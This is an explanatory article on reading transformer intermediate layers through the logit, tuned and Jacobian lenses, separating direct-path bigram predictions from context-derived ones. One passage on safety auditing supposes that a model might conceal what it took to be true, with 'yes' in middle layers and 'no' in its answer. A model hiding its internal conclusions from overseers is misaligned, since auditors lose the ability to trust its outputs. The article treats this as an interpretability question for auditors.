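# Direct-path and attention-derived predictions in the intermediate readouts of transformers

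## What an intermediate readout is, and what can feed it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, one after another, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Normally, the model's last step turns only the final layer's output into a prediction. But the outputs of earlier layers have the same format, so a researcher can run one of them through that last step and get a ranked list of likely next words, called an intermediate readout.

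Whether such a list should be read as the model's guess so far, which is the obvious interpretation, depends on the information that produced it. Some words nearly determine the next one. After "Barack", for example, "Obama" is likely whatever the rest of the sentence was about. A readout might reflect only this kind of word-pair knowledge, or the earlier words might already have shaped it. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms for the network's internal parts.

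### From a token to a prediction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has its own way of splitting. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, mention while introducing a browser tool that teaches non-experts to read model internals. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which this line of work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each of them the model stores a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2, and the embedding matrix $W_E$ is simply the table of these vectors. Looking up a token in $W_E$ gives the starting state at that token's position. (Models also need to encode where in the text each token stands. Some add a position vector at this point, and others handle position inside the attention step.)

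The starting vector then travels up through the layers, a dozen in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP part. Both read the vector at a position, compute something from it, and add the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. After $L$ layers, the vector at position $i$ is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)} \right),$$

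where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is what attention adds in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is what the MLP adds. Nothing overwrites anything here, though a layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers exchange information only by writing to it and reading from it.

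The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position only with itself and earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then computes a vector from the state at each of those positions and adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the residual stream. Attention is the only component that moves information from one position to another (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feedforward layer) acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

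After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model does this at every position, so it makes a prediction after every token, including those in the middle of the prompt.

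An intermediate readout computes a prediction from the partial sum after some layer. The simplest version is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's own normalization and $W_U$ to the partial sum, as if no further layers existed. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), first applies a small correction to the partial sum. They train this correction separately for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

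In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built the newest of these methods, the Jacobian lens, for a somewhat different purpose. It multiplies the state by the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the model's final states, at the same position and at later ones. Its list can therefore include words that the model is disposed to produce several tokens later. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the logit lens and tuned lens as mainly estimating the next token and the Jacobian lens as characterising how a state influences outputs. A Jacobian lens list is not a wrong prediction just because it lacks the next token.

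### Bigram predictions

The simplest useful next-token prediction uses only the current token. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) calls this a bigram prediction and writes it $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$, the probability of a token given the one just before it. One can estimate it from text by dividing the number of times the pair occurs by the number of times its first token occurs. Jurafsky's lecture slides, *Language Modeling*, illustrate this with a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The table below shows three rows of the result.

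| Current token | What follows it, with counts | Bigram prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I | am (2), do (1) | am 2/3, do 1/3 |
| am | Sam (1), end of sentence (1) | 1/2 each |
| Sam | I (1), end of sentence (1) | 1/2 each |

The bigram table has one row for "I", so it gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after every "I", whatever came earlier in the text. Even in this tiny corpus, the earlier text matters. "I" follows "Sam" once, and the next word is "am". "I" opens a sentence twice, and the next word is "am" once and "do" once. A predictor that used one more word of context would therefore give "am" a probability of 1 after "Sam I" and 1/2 after an "I" that opens a sentence.

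Any part of a transformer's computation that depends only on the current token has the same limitation as a table of counts. However complex that part is, it always produces the same scores for a given token.

### Direct path, token-only route, context route

Discussions of early readouts often run together three different things that could be behind them.

The direct path is the most limited source. The embedding is a term in the residual stream's sum, so part of it reaches the unembedding without going through any layer. Multiplying the two matrices, $W_U W_E$, gives this path's scores, with one fixed row for each current token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path can affect only the bigram part of a prediction, because it carries no information from other positions. For example, it might hold the bigram "Barack" followed by "Obama".

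The token-only route includes the direct path, everything the MLP layers compute from the current token, and whatever the attention heads add when a position attends to itself. This is like running the whole model with every position cut off from the others. All the layers still operate, so the prediction at the top may be quite different from what the direct path alone would give, but it can depend only on the current token and its position.

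The context route is everything that uses information from earlier positions. The obvious case is a head copying something from an earlier word into the current position. Less directly, an MLP may also act on a vector that a head has already changed, or a head may fetch information from an earlier position after other heads have moved it there from further back.

A bigram-like readout is therefore no evidence for the direct path in particular, because an MLP can produce one too. Suppose a row of the MLP's first matrix aligns with the embedding of "Barack". When the vector at the current position contains that embedding, the corresponding hidden unit activates. If the second matrix then turns that activation into a vector to which $W_U$ gives a high score for "Obama", the MLP has made a bigram prediction, even if the embedding itself doesn't point towards "Obama". The two mechanisms can produce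 identical lists of predictions. Chang and Bergen's definition rightly doesn't distinguish them, since it concerns what a prediction depends on, not which part of the network computes it.

The token-only route and the context route are easy to define but harder to separate in a running model. Attention usually comes before the MLP in each layer, so even the first MLP receives a vector with some context mixed in. Some models run the two in parallel, and there the first MLP works on the bare embedding. Because an MLP is nonlinear, its output doesn't split neatly into a part due to the token and a part due to the context. A position's attention to itself also depends partly on context, because the attention weights must sum to one and the position's own share shrinks whenever an earlier position receives more weight. How much of a prediction belongs to each route therefore depends partly on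 how an experimenter chooses to separate them.

### One sentence, three contributions

Suppose the text so far is "Michelle Obama came on stage with her husband, Barack", with "Barack" as a single token. The next token could reasonably be "Obama", but the surname has just appeared, and a comma is at least as natural. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what each route might add to the logits of three candidates. They ignore the final normalization, which keeps the contributions from simply adding up in a real model.

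| Contribution | "Obama" | comma | "said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of the token-only route | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Context route | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The direct path alone would give "Obama" a probability of 0.91. Adding the rest of the token-only route raises this to 0.96. The MLP layers in that route strengthen the same word pair and slightly boost tokens that tend to follow any first name. Adding the context route raises the comma to 0.71 and lowers "Obama" to 0.26, because attention heads at the "Barack" position bring in the information that he is somebody's husband and that the family name has already appeared.

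The context could equally have raised the logit for "Obama". A head might attend from "Barack" to the earlier "Obama" and copy it forward, adding 2 to that logit where the table subtracts 2. The readout would then have "Obama" at the top with support from all three sources, but the list alone would not show this. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as replacing the first half of the sentence with another of the same length and checking whether the scores after "Barack" change.

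### Context in the state and context in the readout

The question "At what depth does context start to matter?" has two readings. It can mean the layer at which information from earlier tokens first enters the residual stream at the current position, or the layer at which that information first visibly changes the readout.

Context can enter the residual stream in the first layer, because that layer has attention. Broad descriptions of the stream can obscure this. Jurafsky and Martin write that it represents the current token in the earlier blocks and usually the following token in the highest ones, and Gurnee and colleagues say that at the first layer it encodes little more than the current token's identity. Both descriptions cover what the vector mostly contains, so either is compatible with a small amount of context.

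Context can enter the state before it changes the lens's list, but not after. If two texts end in the same token at the same position, and a lens gives different lists for them at layer 5, then context has entered the state by layer 5, because only the context differs. Identical lists don't show that context has yet to enter. $W_U$ produces many more scores than the state has entries, so almost any change in the state will shift some logits slightly. Whether the shift is noticeable depends on its size and on whether it affects the tokens near the top of the list. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives one reason it might not affect them: an early layer may represent a concept in a form that later layers can use but $W_U$ can't read, since states need to match $W_U$ only near the output.

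Even a perfect lens could also miss information in the state at a position, because later positions use that state too. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, uses the phrases "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", the natural next token is "is" in both, so a correct next-token readout should look much the same. One token later, the right answers are "Tokyo" and "yen". The model may well hold the difference between capital and currency at the "Japan" position, ready for the next position to fetch through attention, while the readout there shows nothing of interest besides "is". Tuomi concludes that a component's absence from the readout is no evidence of its absence from the state. The first description of the logit lens included a milder form of this warning.

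### The readout as a provisional belief

*interpreting GPT* describes the logit lens as showing what the model "believes" (its quotation marks) after each step, and Lincroft and colleagues explain it to beginners as showing what the model would choose if it had to commit right now. These descriptions are accurate by construction at the last layer, where the readout is the model's output, but at earlier layers they are hypotheses about the list of tokens in the readout.

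Suppose that after "her husband, Barack", the readout ranks "Obama" first at layer 3 and a comma first at the final layer. If the layer-3 list came through the token-only route, it would be the same after "Barack" in an unrelated text, so the later layers had no earlier prediction about this sentence to revise. If the layer-3 state already contained information from the context that didn't reach the top of the list, then describing the change as a revised belief would wrongly imply that this information was absent at layer 3.

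Belrose and colleagues also object that if a lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, the changes from layer to layer can't be read as the model updating on evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't drift in a direction that an observer can predict beforehand.

The source of a readout matters more when the readout is supposed to reveal something the output does not. Gurnee and colleagues propose their lens for this purpose, as a tool for auditing the safety of models. An auditor who finds "yes" in the middle layers and "no" in the answer may suspect that the model is concealing what it took to be true. Before concluding this, the auditor needs to know whether "yes" depended on the question or would have followed the last token of the prompt whatever the question was.

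## What the algebra of a transformer implies

Part of how a readout depends on context can be derived from algebra alone. In a sufficiently simplified transformer, the contributions of the current token and of earlier tokens separate exactly, and anyone with the weights can write both as tables without running the model on any text. Real models have components that prevent this exact separation. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest case, a model with no layers.

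### A model with no layers

This model consists of the direct path alone. If $t$ is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else, the logits are $W_U W_E t$. The whole model is therefore one matrix,

$$T = W_U W_E,$$

with a score for every pair of a current token and a next token.

Training moves these scores towards a definite target. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Take all the places in the training text where the current token is $a$, and let $P(b \mid a)$ be the bigram prediction for $b$, counted from that text. If the model gives $b$ the probability $q(b \mid a)$, its average loss over these places is

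$$-\sum_b P(b \mid a) \log q(b \mid a).$$

This is lowest when $q$ equals $P$ for every $b$. Softmax produces these probabilities if the logit of each $b$ is $\log P(b \mid a)$ plus a constant shared by all $b$. So the best $W_U W_E$ is a table of bigram log-likelihoods. In the three-sentence corpus about Sam, the ideal logit after "I" is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, higher for "am" than for "do".

In practice the fit can only be approximate. A model with the vocabulary and width of the largest GPT-2 would have to produce about 2.5 billion pair scores from two matrices of 80 million numbers each, so it can't store every pair separately.

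The name "unembedding" is a little misleading here because it suggests that $W_U$ undoes $W_E$. A matrix that did so would predict that every token repeats itself.

### One layer of attention

Now add a single attention layer, still without MLPs or normalization. The state at position $i$ is the embedding plus the output of each head, and $W_U$ multiplies the sum. Multiplying everything out gives

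$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The direct path appears here unchanged, and each head $h$ adds a term. $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ is the matrix it applies to the vector it moves. Elhage and colleagues call this decomposition path expansion, because each term corresponds to one route from a token to the logits.

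For each head, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is again a table over pairs of tokens, showing how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A separate table, $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$, gives the scores that softmax turns into attention weights. Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind" that consist of an earlier token, a gap of any length, the current token and the next token. Many of the heads they examined copied, meaning that they mainly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. By an eigenvalue-based summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this.

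An attention head splits a three-token pattern over two tables. The current token helps determine where the head attends, but what the head then adds depends only on the earlier token. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and such errors were common in the trained models. The direct path can partly compensate by favouring "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", but it then does so whether or not "keep" came earlier.

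The sum over $j$ also includes the current position, where the head's table acts on the current token. There it serves as another table of word pairs, scaled by the attention weight $A^h_{ii}$. Even this tiny model can therefore hold bigram knowledge in its attention heads as well as in the direct path.

### Logits add, probabilities do not

Suppose a text about a president's middle name ends in "Barack", and an attention head has moved information from "middle name" to that position. The logits below are invented and cover a three-token vocabulary.

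| | "Obama" | "Hussein" | "said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from the direct path | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities from the direct path alone | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Logits from the head | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the logits | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probabilities from the sum | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The head alone would give "Hussein" a probability of 0.94, and the direct path alone would give it 0.11. The model adds their logits, which is equivalent to multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one. The result is 0.87, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give about 0.53.

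As a result, the same contribution from context can change the readout by different amounts. If the direct path had given "Obama" a logit of 8 instead of 3, the head would have added the same amount to the logit of "Hussein" but raised its probability only from 0.001 to 0.05. "Obama" would still lead with 0.95, and the list would look like a pure bigram prediction.

Also, only the differences between logits matter. The head's contribution of (−1, 3, 0) has the same effect as (0, 4, 1), so "the head lowers Obama" can only mean that it lowers Obama's logit relative to those of other candidates.

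### What is left for the direct path

Elhage and colleagues warn against treating $W_U W_E$ as a large model's bigram table. Training constrains the sum of all the paths, and other parts of a larger model also predict some of the bigram statistics, so the direct path only needs to supply the rest. They suggest that the rest is often bigrams that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If $W_U W_E$ fits the bigram statistics poorly, the full model may still predict them well.

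In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for example, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has an MLP but no normalization, so each logit is an exact sum of a direct, an attention and an MLP contribution. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting the last token, "E", after "IN". The direct path, which here includes the position embedding, scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because all three score it fairly high.

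The largest weight in the direct path from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner, Wu and Batson confirmed that this weight makes the predictions slightly worse. They attribute such weights to interference, which occurs because the model stores far more word pairs in its vectors than they have room for. Some pairs therefore get scores that nothing in the data supports. This weight does little damage because the contributions of other paths outweigh it. Its estimated effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token. Even the top entry in a direct-path table may therefore be a token that the model never predicts.

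### When input and output share a matrix

Many models have tied embeddings, meaning that $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying for recurrent networks, where it saved parameters and improved predictions. GPT-2 has tied embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as other examples, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as models with separate matrices.

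Tying turns the direct path into $W_E^T W_E$. The score for $b$ after $a$ is then the dot product of their embeddings, $e_a \cdot e_b$, which is the same in either order. "Francisco" gets the same logit after "San" as "San" gets after "Francisco", although only one of these orders is common. (The probabilities can differ somewhat, because softmax divides by a different sum for each current token.)

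The score of a token after itself is $e_a \cdot e_a$, the squared length of its own embedding. Another token can score higher only if its embedding is longer and points in a similar enough direction. The direct path of a tied model therefore tends to predict that the current token repeats. *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2024) found that words with similar meanings tend to get similar input embeddings. After the current token itself, the direct path would then tend to favour words that could replace it over words that could follow it, such as "blue" over "car" when the current token is "red".

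A later layer has to supply the ordered pairs of tokens. An MLP can do this, as with "Barack" and "Obama", because its input and output matrices are separate, so it can make "Francisco" more likely after "San" without making "San" more likely after "Francisco". The MLP also has to outweigh the tendency to predict the current token again.

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a logit-lens printout for GPT-2-large that is consistent with this account. The input was "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". After the first block, the top prediction at five of the eight positions was the current token. At two others, the top predictions were "bie" after "new" and "fig" after "Trans", as in "newbie" and "transfigure". These ordered pairs presumably come from the first block, but a printout for one sentence can't establish their origin.

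Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices don't have this built-in tendency to repeat the input token. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its unembedding in several such models and found the two largely orthogonal, so the dot product that would produce the repetition is close to zero. The first readout may therefore repeat the input in one model and not in another for reasons unrelated to how early each uses context.

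### Where exact splitting fails

In every transformer, if the scale of the final normalization is treated as fixed, each logit is the sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution. Each component's contribution can depend on the current token, the context or both, and separating these requires splitting the component's output according to its inputs.

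An MLP's output can't be split into token and context parts in this way. Suppose a hidden unit receives 2 from the current token's embedding and −3 from an attention head, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero. It would output 2 given only the token part and zero given only the context part, and these add up to 2 rather than the actual output. One could say that the token contributed 2 and the context removed it, or that neither contributed anything, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either description.

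Normalization causes a milder problem. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread and applies fixed weights. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division scales all paths by the same number, but that number depends on the whole vector, including what attention has added. If later layers add so much that the spread quadruples, a direct-path contribution of 3 shrinks to 0.75, even though no layer acted on it specifically.

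Attention weights depend on the tokens as well. Elhage and colleagues remove this dependence by running the model twice, recording the attention patterns in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. In an attention-only model without normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. But this function doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, which can be most of what needs explaining in a two-layer model.

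"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the induction head as its main example. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position. A second-layer head uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, then raises the logit of the token that followed it. The change in the logits comes through the second-layer head, so the sum over paths attributes none of it to the first-layer head, even though the prediction depends on that head. In the two-layer model the paper analyses, paths that carry information through two heads in succession barely reduced the loss, but the paper stresses that this result doesn't cover one head's influence on another's attention pattern. An early layer can therefore process context that a prediction needs without that context affecting the logits until a later layer.

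### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues tried to extend path expansion to complete models. If every block were linear, a network with $L$ blocks would be an exact sum of $2^L$ paths, since each path either goes through a given block or skips it. With 32 blocks, that makes about 4.3 billion paths. For nonlinear blocks they replace a function $f$ by its Taylor polynomial around a chosen point $x_0$, which mathematicians call a jet:

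$$J^k f(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\, D^j f(x_0)\,(x - x_0)^{\otimes j}.$$

At order zero, the jet of $f$ at $x_0$ is the constant $f(x_0)$. At order one, it adds a correction linear in $x - x_0$. When the input to $f$ is a sum of several parts, the expansion is a weighted average of jets, one centered on each part, with weights that sum to one. The remainder is the difference between $f$ and this average.

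A network with two blocks, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, starts from the embedding, now written $x_0$. The first block adds $x_1 = \gamma_1(x_0)$ to it, and the second adds $\gamma_2(x_0 + x_1)$. Expanding the second block around $x_0$ and $x_1$ separately, and then expanding the final readout step in the same way, produces four paths: the direct path, one through $\gamma_1$ only, one through $\gamma_2$ only, and one through both. If $\gamma_1$ is an attention layer and $\gamma_2$ an MLP, the direct path and the path through the MLP alone depend only on the current token, while the two paths through attention carry context (leaving aside a position's attention to itself). An interaction between token and context inside the MLP, as in the example of the hidden unit, ends up in the remainder or in the weights.

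Chen and colleagues show that a first-order expansion can be exact for units like the one above. It is exact only because the weight on the token-only path varies with the context. The correct weight is 0 when the context contributes −3 and 1 when it contributes −1.

#### The logit lens as a jet

The logit lens is the simplest case. The decoder $\mathrm{Dec}$ (the final normalization and unembedding) maps the final state $h_L$ to logits. Replacing the decoder with its order-zero jet around the intermediate state $h_\ell$ gives the logit lens, $\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell)$, and leaves everything the later layers do in the remainder.

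Chen and colleagues also try the first-order version. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens put "Supporters" first at every position of the Transformer sentence for the first 20 of 32 blocks. The first-order lens already matched the model's final top token at five of eight positions after block 1. They suggest that it may trace indirect effects of early layers. The formula offers a less exciting explanation, because the first-order readout is

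$$\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell) + D\,\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell),$$

and the final state $h_L$ appears in it. If the decoder were linear, this lens would reproduce the model's output at every layer, however little the early layers had computed. Its early agreement is no evidence of an early prediction.

Another version builds a jet around each block's own output and combines the jets. Chen and colleagues measure its fit by the cosine similarity between the expanded logits and the real ones, which is often close to 1. This measure is lenient, since an order-zero expansion of GPT-2-large on the same sentence reached 0.980 even though its top token differed from the model's at four of eight positions.

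#### Bigram tables from the weights

Paths that avoid attention depend on a single token, so evaluating them for every token in the vocabulary gives a complete bigram table without any text. Chen and colleagues did this for the direct path and for paths through one MLP at a time, giving each MLP the bare embedding as its input. In OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, they found that some MLPs specialised in particular endings or word pairs. To check this, they removed the MLP and measured the change in the logit of the pair's second token. The table gives a selection of these results.

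| Model | MLP removed | What its bigram table promotes | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 3 | "-ing" | −0.58 |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | "'t" | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 19 | "-s" | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | "-ing" | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ing" | −9.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | "-ly" | −9.14 |

All the changes have the predicted sign, and several are large. They support the idea that token-only computation continues well past the first layers of both 32-layer models. But a raw logit also falls if removing an MLP lowers every logit, and the removal changes the input to all later layers. In normal use, an MLP halfway up the model never receives a bare embedding, so its table describes a response to an artificial input.

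Attention heads gave much weaker results. Tables for the first attention layer of OLMo-7B contained recognisable skip-trigrams, such as "for … purposes", but removing the relevant heads lowered the logits by only 0.0001 to 0.157. Chen and colleagues think that other components may do the same job and that the tables omit many of the paths through each head.

They also tracked OLMo-7B's bigram scores over 555,000 training steps. The score for "make sure" was still rising at the end, while the score for "at least" rose very high and then fell. They suggest that it fell because the model later saw more of the words that can follow "at". The fall could equally come from other parts of the model taking over the prediction of "least" after "at", so that the paths in the table contributed less to it.

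Bigram tables can also stay almost the same while a model's behaviour changes. Llama-2-7B scores 21.25 on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and its chat version scores 0. Yet the total probability of a list of toxic word pairs, computed from the weights, fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat training hid the toxic associations without erasing them, and difficult prompts still brought out toxic text. A bigram table can therefore miss nearly all of what determines a model's output.

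Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion isn't unique, because the researcher chooses the points, the order and the weights. They also acknowledge that the remainder doesn't have to vanish at higher orders, and they expect it to be large for bigram tables. Since they define the remainder as whatever the paths leave out, the paths and remainder always add up exactly to the model, even if the chosen paths describe it poorly.

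### What training builds first

Path expansions take the weights as given. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives the weights that gradient descent produces early in training. Its theoretical model has attention layers and residual connections but no MLPs. The model's token vectors have one dimension per vocabulary token, so a single output matrix replaces $W_U W_E$.

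When training starts from very small weights, the model gives every token nearly the same probability, $1/|V|$ for a vocabulary of size $|V|$. The gradient then moves the score of each pair in proportion to

$$\bar B_{ab} = P(a)\left(P(b \mid a) - \frac{1}{|V|}\right),$$

which is positive if $b$ follows $a$ more often than uniform guessing would suggest. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $s\eta\bar B$. This isn't yet the table of log-likelihoods that a model without layers would end up with, but it is the first move towards one.

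The other weights combine this bigram term with two more statistics. The context term, $\bar\Phi$, measures how often one token appears anywhere before another, as "pond" does before "fish". The interchangeability term, $\bar B^T \bar B$, is large for tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad". The formulas give the following leading coefficients after five steps at a learning rate of 0.005.

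| Weights | Statistics in the leading term | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | bigram | 0.025 |
| Value matrices (what attention moves) | context, bigram | 0.00025 |
| Query-key matrices (where attention goes) | interchangeability, context | 0.00000002 |

The coefficients multiply matrices of different sizes, so they indicate the order in which effects appear better than their relative strength. Bigram predictions appear first, and the effects of learned attention patterns appear last.

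To test the proof, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on children's stories in passages of 200 tokens. For this model, too, the proof covers about five steps, but the formulas stayed accurate for much longer. Over 100 epochs at the same learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998. At ten times that rate, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35.

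They then compared the theory with Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with MLPs, by feeding it single tokens and examining how the resulting states related to each other. Agreement was strong at almost every layer early in training, then faded, starting with the earlier layers. A single-token input has no context, so this part of the test concerns the token-only route.

The theorem assigns the same leading terms to every attention layer, so at this stage of training the layers don't yet differ in what they do. The result therefore doesn't mean that a finished model makes bigram predictions in its early layers and contextual ones in its later layers. If a trained model's layers do differ by depth, that difference develops later in training.

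## What readouts show layer by layer

Researchers usually use lenses to study how the layers of a trained model differ. All the lenses show next-token predictions improving towards the last layer. They differ much more in what they show in the early layers, partly because each lens itself affects the readout.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

Applied to the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the logit lens is

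$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This requires no training. A researcher runs the model on a text, saves the state at every layer and position, and applies the formula to each saved state. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist did this with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract.

The early guesses were generally wrong, but many were sensible continuations of the last token or two. After "aut", the beginning of "autoregressive", an early top guess was "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor". This neuroscience term might well occur to someone who saw only "aut", but it is an odd guess in an abstract about language models. After "model with 175", which the abstract continues with "billion", the early top guess was "million", and later a comma.

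nostalgebraist considered the idea that the first layers turn each token into a representation of the kind of word that usually follows it, which would amount to a bigram prediction. In that case the earliest readouts should look like guesses made without context. Often they did, but just as often they were nonsense such as "Garland".

The other early finding was that the input token seemed to vanish after the first layer. nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input, the late ones to resemble the output, and the middle ones to show a gradual change. To compare readouts, the post used the KL divergence,

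$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_b p(b)\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)},$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical and large when $q$ gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. With the model's final output as $p$, the divergence was enormous for the bare embedding, dropped sharply after the first layer, and then shrank smoothly.

A later addendum to the post qualifies this. KL divergence changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped, and with the input's distribution as $p$, the jump at the first layer was far smaller. The difference arises because the readout of a bare embedding puts almost all its probability on the current token, which is rarely the next one, so nearly any less concentrated distribution is a much better prediction. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Three commas in the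 same passage had very different ranks, so the rank didn't depend on the token alone.

The disappearance isn't universal even within the GPT-2 family. In Chen and colleagues' printout, GPT-2-large still mostly repeated its input after the first block.

Chang and Bergen measured the first layer's effect more systematically, using 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its states back to the embeddings and another from its states to the final states, then calculated how far each map rotated the states. In GPT-2 large, the first layer raised the median rotation back to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and lowered the median rotation to the final states from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. This supports the idea of an abrupt change in the first layer, but doesn't show whether the change came from the current token or from attention to earlier ones. The remaining 46.3 degrees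 are also a problem for the logit lens, which applies no rotation.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures of the logit lens to two causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. Different layers may also store the same information along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$, called the bias:

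$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Both stay the same for all tokens and texts. Training adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output. Belrose and colleagues chose this target over the true next token so that the lens would have no incentive to learn things the model hasn't learned. They started every matrix at the identity, which changes nothing, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

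Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the Pythia models and the similarly built GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens's perplexity tended to fall smoothly with depth and was much lower than the logit lens's.

The logit lens failed in BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model, and in Meta's OPT 125M. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token, which may be little evidence of the prediction the model is forming. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many positions, its predictions diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B diverge by only 0.0068 bits.

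Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same parts of the state as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In a related test on Pythia 160M, they replaced part of the state with values from a different text and compared how the two outputs changed. The changes matched better in later layers, so the evidence for the lens is weakest in early layers, where the question about bigram predictions arises.

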